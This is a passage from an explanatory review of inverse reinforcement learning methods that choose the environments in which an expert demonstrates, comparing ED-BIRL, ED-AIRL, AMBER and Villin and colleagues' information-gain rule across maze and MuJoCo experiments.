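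Kleine Buening and colleagues present this as an approximation, and it can fail even in a small maze. Suppose that at the start, the person can take a square worth 1 or go through a door to a room the builder chooses. One possible room has square B, worth +1 or −1, and the other has square D, worth 2 or 0. In either room, the person can also stay put for 0. Judged from inside the room, B has a regret of 1/2 and D has none, because going to D is never worse than staying put. The search therefore picks the room with B. But the whole maze then has a regret of 0, because the square worth 1 is always at least as good as B. With D behind the door, the regret would have been 1/2, since the learner would not know whether to give up a certain 1 for a square worth 2 or 0.

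If the allowed environments do not have this structure, the learner can compute the regret of each one directly, or of a random subset. This can be slow, because the learner has to find an optimal policy for every combination of environment and candidate reward.

### The maze test

The first experiment used a grid maze with three goal squares worth 1 each, strips of lava worth −1, and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The learner could add, remove or move obstacles, but not the goals or the lava. It chose three mazes, one per round, and received two expert trajectories from each. For comparison, Kleine Buening and colleagues ran the same Bayesian IRL method on demonstrations from a single fixed maze and from random mazes, in which each square held an obstacle with probability 0.3. The simulated experts were Boltzmann-rational, as the learner assumed.

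After three rounds, ED-BIRL had located all three goals and all the lava strips. In the fixed maze, the learner found only the nearest goal, in the top right corner. The random mazes did not reveal all three goals either.

A second test layout had vertical strips of lava that made it hard to steer the expert to the right-hand side. ED-BIRL again found all three goals, because each new maze forced the expert to visit one that the learner did not yet know about. The fixed maze and the random mazes each revealed only one goal. In an early draft, Kleine Buening and colleagues reported that the learner also recovered the upper lava region but estimated the lower one less precisely. They added that the lower region mattered less for performance.

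Some random mazes cut the expert off from every goal, and Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that these "yield no information at all". They therefore ran a further test on random mazes with no obstacles near the expert's starting corner, and allowed eight rounds instead of three. The learner still did not find all three goals, because the expert's best route always led to the top right.

Villin and colleagues later found that unsolvable mazes can be useful. In their simulations, about a third of the available mazes were unsolvable, and their own selection rule often picked one. If the expert can move around but can't reach the goals, it wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

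The evidence from the maze test is pictures of the chosen mazes and the estimated rewards for these few layouts. They clearly show how the method works, but Kleine Buening and colleagues did not report how often it finds all the goals across many mazes, or how often random selection would.

### The test on random environments

For a numerical comparison in the second experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues randomly generated a base MDP with 50 states and 4 actions. They created demo environments by varying its dynamics, with 15 options for each state. For any state and action, the probabilities of the next states could differ from those in the base environment by at most 0.5 in total, so at most a quarter of the probability could move to different next states. They created 500 test environments in a similar way, and only the base environment was in both sets.

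The learner saw one trajectory from a simulated expert in each of ten rounds. To evaluate the learner's estimate, Kleine Buening and colleagues computed the best policy for the posterior mean reward in every test environment and measured that policy's loss under the true reward. They averaged the results over five randomly generated MDPs.

ED-BIRL had a lower loss than both random selection and the fixed base environment throughout the ten rounds. The comparison with random selection matters most, because the experiments on the cooperative game did not include one. It suggests that ED-BIRL's choice of environments helps more than variety alone, although five MDPs are a small sample. Lemma 4.1 does not cover this result, since the test environments were outside the allowed set. All three methods did worse as the test environments became less like the base.

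ED-BIRL, which chose the environments for its ten demonstrations, did slightly better than the learner that had watched the expert only in the base environment, even when the test took place in that environment.

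## Whether chosen environments beat random ones

ED-BIRL keeps a table with an entry for every state, so it cannot handle a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. For continuous tasks like this, Kleine Buening and colleagues built a second algorithm, ED-AIRL, and compared it with domain randomisation, in which the learner picks environments at random.

### Learning a reward by spotting imitations

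ED-AIRL builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018. AIRL trains two models against each other. A policy π produces behaviour, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given step, from state s to state s′ by action a, came from the expert and not from the policy:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, s′)) / (exp(f(s, s′)) + π(a | s))

The policy trains with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, so it earns more for steps that look like the expert's. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to pick up subtler differences. The function f has two parts:

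f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward the learner keeps, and h is a shaping term. Over a long trajectory the h terms cancel, apart from the one for the starting state, which the policy cannot affect. So h can account for the value a state has only because of the layout. For example, a square next to a goal is useful until someone builds a wall between them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend AIRL to several environments by giving each environment its own policy, discriminator and shaping term, and using the same reward function g for all of them. This reward depends only on the state, because the same action can have different effects in different environments.

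AIRL produces a single reward estimate instead of a posterior, so ED-AIRL needs a substitute for the posterior to compute regret. After each round, the learner runs ordinary AIRL on the demonstrations from the newest environment alone. It treats the separate estimates from all the environments so far as equally weighted posterior samples. It also runs the extended version of AIRL on all the demonstrations together to get its best guess of the reward. It then chooses the environment where a policy trained on that best guess has the highest average regret under the separate estimates.

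This is a cruder version of the maximin rule. A posterior gives less weight to a candidate reward when later demonstrations contradict it, but ED-AIRL's separate estimates stay in the set with equal weight. Suppose the expert went to goal A in the first maze and to goal B in the second, so that one estimate rewards only A and the other only B. The best guess might correctly reward both. In a third maze where B is nearer, a policy based on the best guess goes to B, which is a loss under the first estimate, so the learner may request a demonstration it doesn't need. Lemma 4.1 also doesn't apply, because the best guess is not the average of the estimates.

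### Results in continuous control

The main comparison used four tasks. In a continuous maze, the agent earns a point for each target it collects, in any order, and is penalized for moving. The other three tasks use bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a snake-like swimmer. For each task, Kleine Buening and colleagues made 20 demo environments, including the unmodified base environment, and 10 separate test environments. They created the variations by adding walls to the maze or changing the body and gravity in MuJoCo.

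Every method received 50 expert trajectories. ED-AIRL and the random learner both began with the base environment and then picked more, for a total of ten mazes with five trajectories each, or five MuJoCo environments with ten each. Ordinary AIRL saw all 50 trajectories in the base environment, as did behavioural cloning, which learns no reward and simply copies the expert's action in each situation. To evaluate a learned reward, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a new policy on it in every test environment and scored that policy by the true reward. On their scale, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 that of the expert. The scores below are averages with standard errors, over 5 runs for the maze and 10 for the other tasks:

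| Task | Chosen (ED-AIRL) | Random | Base only (AIRL) | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 27 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 ± 1 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | 69 ± 1 |

The last row, for a four-legged body, and the score of 27 for behavioural cloning on Hopper appear only in the paper's appendix. The main table lists that score as −6, apparently by mistake, since the entry repeats another method's score on HalfCheetah.

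The evidence that several environments are better than one is fairly strong. On the four main tasks, AIRL averaged 37 in the base environment and 51 with random environments, a gain of 14 points with a standard error of about 5.5. The one exception is the maze, where the random learner scored 53 and AIRL 52.

The maze experiment also shows how a reward learned in a single environment can fail in others. The expert in the base maze always collected the target on the right first, then the middle one, then the left. AIRL learned a reward that favoured this order, and when the right-hand target was walled off, that reward penalised the agent for collecting the others. ED-AIRL's reward favoured no particular order. More demonstrations in the base maze did not significantly improve AIRL's performance on the demo mazes, while ED-AIRL improved until it levelled off at about 65 after 25 trajectories.

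The evidence that choosing environments is better than picking them at random is weaker. Choosing adds another 6 points on average, with a standard error of about 6. ED-AIRL scored slightly lower than the random learner on Hopper and HalfCheetah. It scored 18 points higher in the maze and 16 points higher on Swimmer, but these leads are uncertain, with standard errors of about 12 and 13.

ED-AIRL's lead in the maze may come partly from avoiding useless environments. In one of the 20 demo mazes, the agent could not move. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately made this maze uninformative. ED-AIRL consistently avoided it, another uninformative maze and those that resembled the base maze. A random learner that picks nine of the other 19 mazes has a 47% chance of spending five trajectories on the one where the agent can't move. Avoiding such mazes is a benefit of choosing environments, but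 a person could also have removed them by hand.

### Tasks where copying worked better

On Swimmer, behavioural cloning scored 130, far more than any method that learned a reward. (Scores can exceed 100, presumably because the experts were imperfect trained programs.) GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a discriminator cannot distinguish it from the expert, scored 110. Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that the copied policies on Swimmer were extremely robust to changes in gravity and body. There was therefore little need to learn a reward on Swimmer. The maze was the only task where ED-AIRL beat both random selection and direct imitation.

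On Ant, all three reward-learning methods did worse than a random policy, while behavioural cloning scored 69 and GAIL 75. AIRL was already known to fail on the standard version of this task, and earlier researchers had modified the task. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the standard version to see whether using several environments would help, but it did not.

RIME, an imitation method designed for demonstrations from several environments, scored 53 on Hopper, roughly matching ED-AIRL, but scored below 0 on the other tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that their environments differed much more than those in the original RIME study.

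ED-AIRL also needs a lot of computation. To make its k-th choice, the learner has to train k policies in every candidate environment, one for its best guess and one for each of the k − 1 separate estimates, so the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. To save time, the learner chose from only a random sample of the demo environments in each round, ten in the maze and five in MuJoCo. This still required about 540 training runs for the maze and 70 for each MuJoCo task, which took between half a day and a day on one machine. The small samples may also have reduced the advantage of choosing. Kleine Buening and colleagues also report that AIRL's estimates were unstable, and suggest that a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the reward directly, might work better.

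### Choosing by information

Other researchers choose environments by how much a demonstration would reveal, regardless of what the learner would lose without it. Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) presented an algorithm that generates environments on this principle in *AMBER*, a paper at the ICML workshop that Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis co-organised. They report that it finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning. According to Villin and colleagues, AMBER maximises the entropy of the behaviour, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

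Unpredictable behaviour is informative if it depends on the unknown reward, but not if the expert is acting at random, as in the jail square that Bajgar and colleagues used to test an entropy rule. Their own rule avoids this problem by maximising the expected information gain:

EIG(T) = E[log P(τ | R, T) − log P(τ | T)]

The average is over the rewards R that the learner considers possible and the trajectories τ that an expert with each reward might produce in environment T. The first probability is conditional on the reward being R, and the second is an average over all the candidate rewards. In the jail, the expert would act randomly in the same way whatever the reward, so the two probabilities are equal and the gain is 0.

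The information rule can disagree with the maximin rule, which rated the open and walled mazes equally when square B was worth either 1 or 0. With A walled off, a person goes to B every time if it is worth 1, and perhaps half the time if it is worth 0. A demonstration in the walled maze therefore gives about 0.31 bits of information on average, compared with 0 in the open maze, so the information rule selects the walled maze. That information is useful only if B's exact value matters in some later maze.

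Bajgar and colleagues' formula could be used to select dynamics, but in their experiments the learner selected only the expert's starting square. They used a 6 × 6 grid with three types of terrain whose penalties were unknown, and a 7 × 7 grid with a random reward on every square. On both grids, choosing the square by the information rule left less uncertainty about the reward and led to better policies than choosing it at random or by the entropy rules.

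They also asked whether to request whole trajectories or single actions. The learner learned more from a whole trajectory than from one action in one state. But trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner learned more from that many single actions in separately chosen states than from one trajectory. They concluded that the choice depends on how hard each is to obtain. A driver, for instance, may find it easier to drive for a while than to label many unrelated moments.

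### A guarantee for choosing environments

Villin and colleagues describe their algorithms for selecting dynamics as the first with a guarantee on how many demonstrations are needed to learn a transferable reward. Amin and Singh's earlier guarantee assumed the experimenter sees the expert's complete policy, while Villin and colleagues' learner sees only trajectories. They assume a finite set of environments with finitely many states, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume the expert maximizes this reward plus a bonus of known size for varying its actions. They aim to keep the loss small even in the worst environment of the set.

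They measure the information in environment P by a matrix H_P, the second derivative of the expert's optimal value with respect to the feature weights. For a change v in the weights, the number vᵀH_P v says how strongly the expert's behaviour in P would respond. If it is 0, no number of demonstrations in P can detect the change. After k rounds, H_k is the sum of the matrices for the environments chosen so far, and the information gain of P is

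g_k(P) = max_v (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_k v)

The learner picks the environment with the highest gain, using its current estimate of the reward to calculate the matrices. Suppose a reward has two unknown weights. Each round in environment 1 provides 4 units of information about the first weight only, and each round in environment 2 provides 1 unit about the second only. After ten rounds in environment 1 and one in environment 2, the learner has 40 units about the first weight and 1 about the second. The gain is then 4/40 = 0.1 for environment 1 and 1/1 = 1 for environment 2. The learner picks environment 2 because it knows less about the second weight.

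At first the learner's estimate is too poor for this calculation, so the algorithm begins with a warm-up in which it takes the environments in turn. If the warm-up uses at most half of n rounds, with m trajectories in each, then with high probability the loss in the worst environment is at most of the order of

d⋆ · d_U / (n · m)

apart from logarithmic factors and provided that m is not too large. Here d_U is the number of independent changes to the reward that the set of environments can detect, and d⋆ measures the noise in the demonstrations. Twice as many demonstrations therefore roughly halve the bound. The number of environments does not appear in it, although it affects the length of the warm-up. In an environment outside the set, there may be a further loss from aspects of the reward that no environment in the set reveals, which more demonstrations cannot reduce. The same is true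 of the loss caused by an expert who is not quite optimal.

The guarantee is of little use for realistic budgets because the length of the warm-up grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a demonstration. With the settings of Villin and colleagues' experiments, which used 100-step demonstrations, the formula requires hundreds of millions of rounds, but they ran 100. They acknowledge that the condition is conservative and instead set the warm-up to a third of the budget.

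The theory also favours active choice over taking turns only if there are more environments than detectable changes to the reward. One experiment used 10 environments with 20 states and 5 actions. By Cao and colleagues' count, a single environment of that size already determines about 80 numbers, so the theory doesn't favour active choice there. Whether choosing helps in practice has to be judged from the experimental results.

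### Comparison with the 2024 rule

Villin and colleagues built sets of ten random environments, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table shows this loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs, with standard errors of at most 0.22. In the "uniform" sets, the environments differed to a similar degree, while in the "uneven" sets some stood out much more than others.

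| Method | Uniform sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Maximin regret (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the uniform sets, nearly all the improvement comes from using several environments, and the 2024 rule does slightly worse than taking turns among them. In the uneven sets, choosing matters more than variety. Taking turns reduces the loss by about 5 points compared with a single environment, and choosing by information gain reduces it by another 7. The 2024 rule achieves a little under half of that further 7-point reduction.

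This pattern may help to explain ED-AIRL's mixed results. Choosing helped most in the maze, where some demo environments were useless. But the uniform and uneven sets also differ in how similar their environments are. By the angle measure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proposed, the uniform environments were only 0.03 radians apart on average, far below the intended 0.79, while the uneven ones were 0.57 apart. Choosing may thus have mattered little in the uniform sets because the environments were so alike.

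A second experiment used sets of 100 mazes. Without a warm-up, the new rule needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It also beat the 2024 rule in these sets and in smaller ones of 5 and 20 mazes. Both comparisons test the 2024 selection rule but not ED-BIRL as a whole, because Villin and colleagues replaced its Bayesian inference with the method they used for their own algorithm. The new rule also takes less computation, since it reuses policies the learner has already computed when estimating the reward.

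The warm-up that the proof requires made results worse in both experiments. Villin and colleagues suggest that it may be unnecessary because the rule naturally starts with environments that reveal something new.

They also tried a version that selects all the environments before the expert demonstrates anything. It came close to the adaptive version on the random environments, but did worse than taking turns in the mazes. They have not yet tested any version on continuous control, where they propose using a neural network to learn the features and applying their rule to its last layer.
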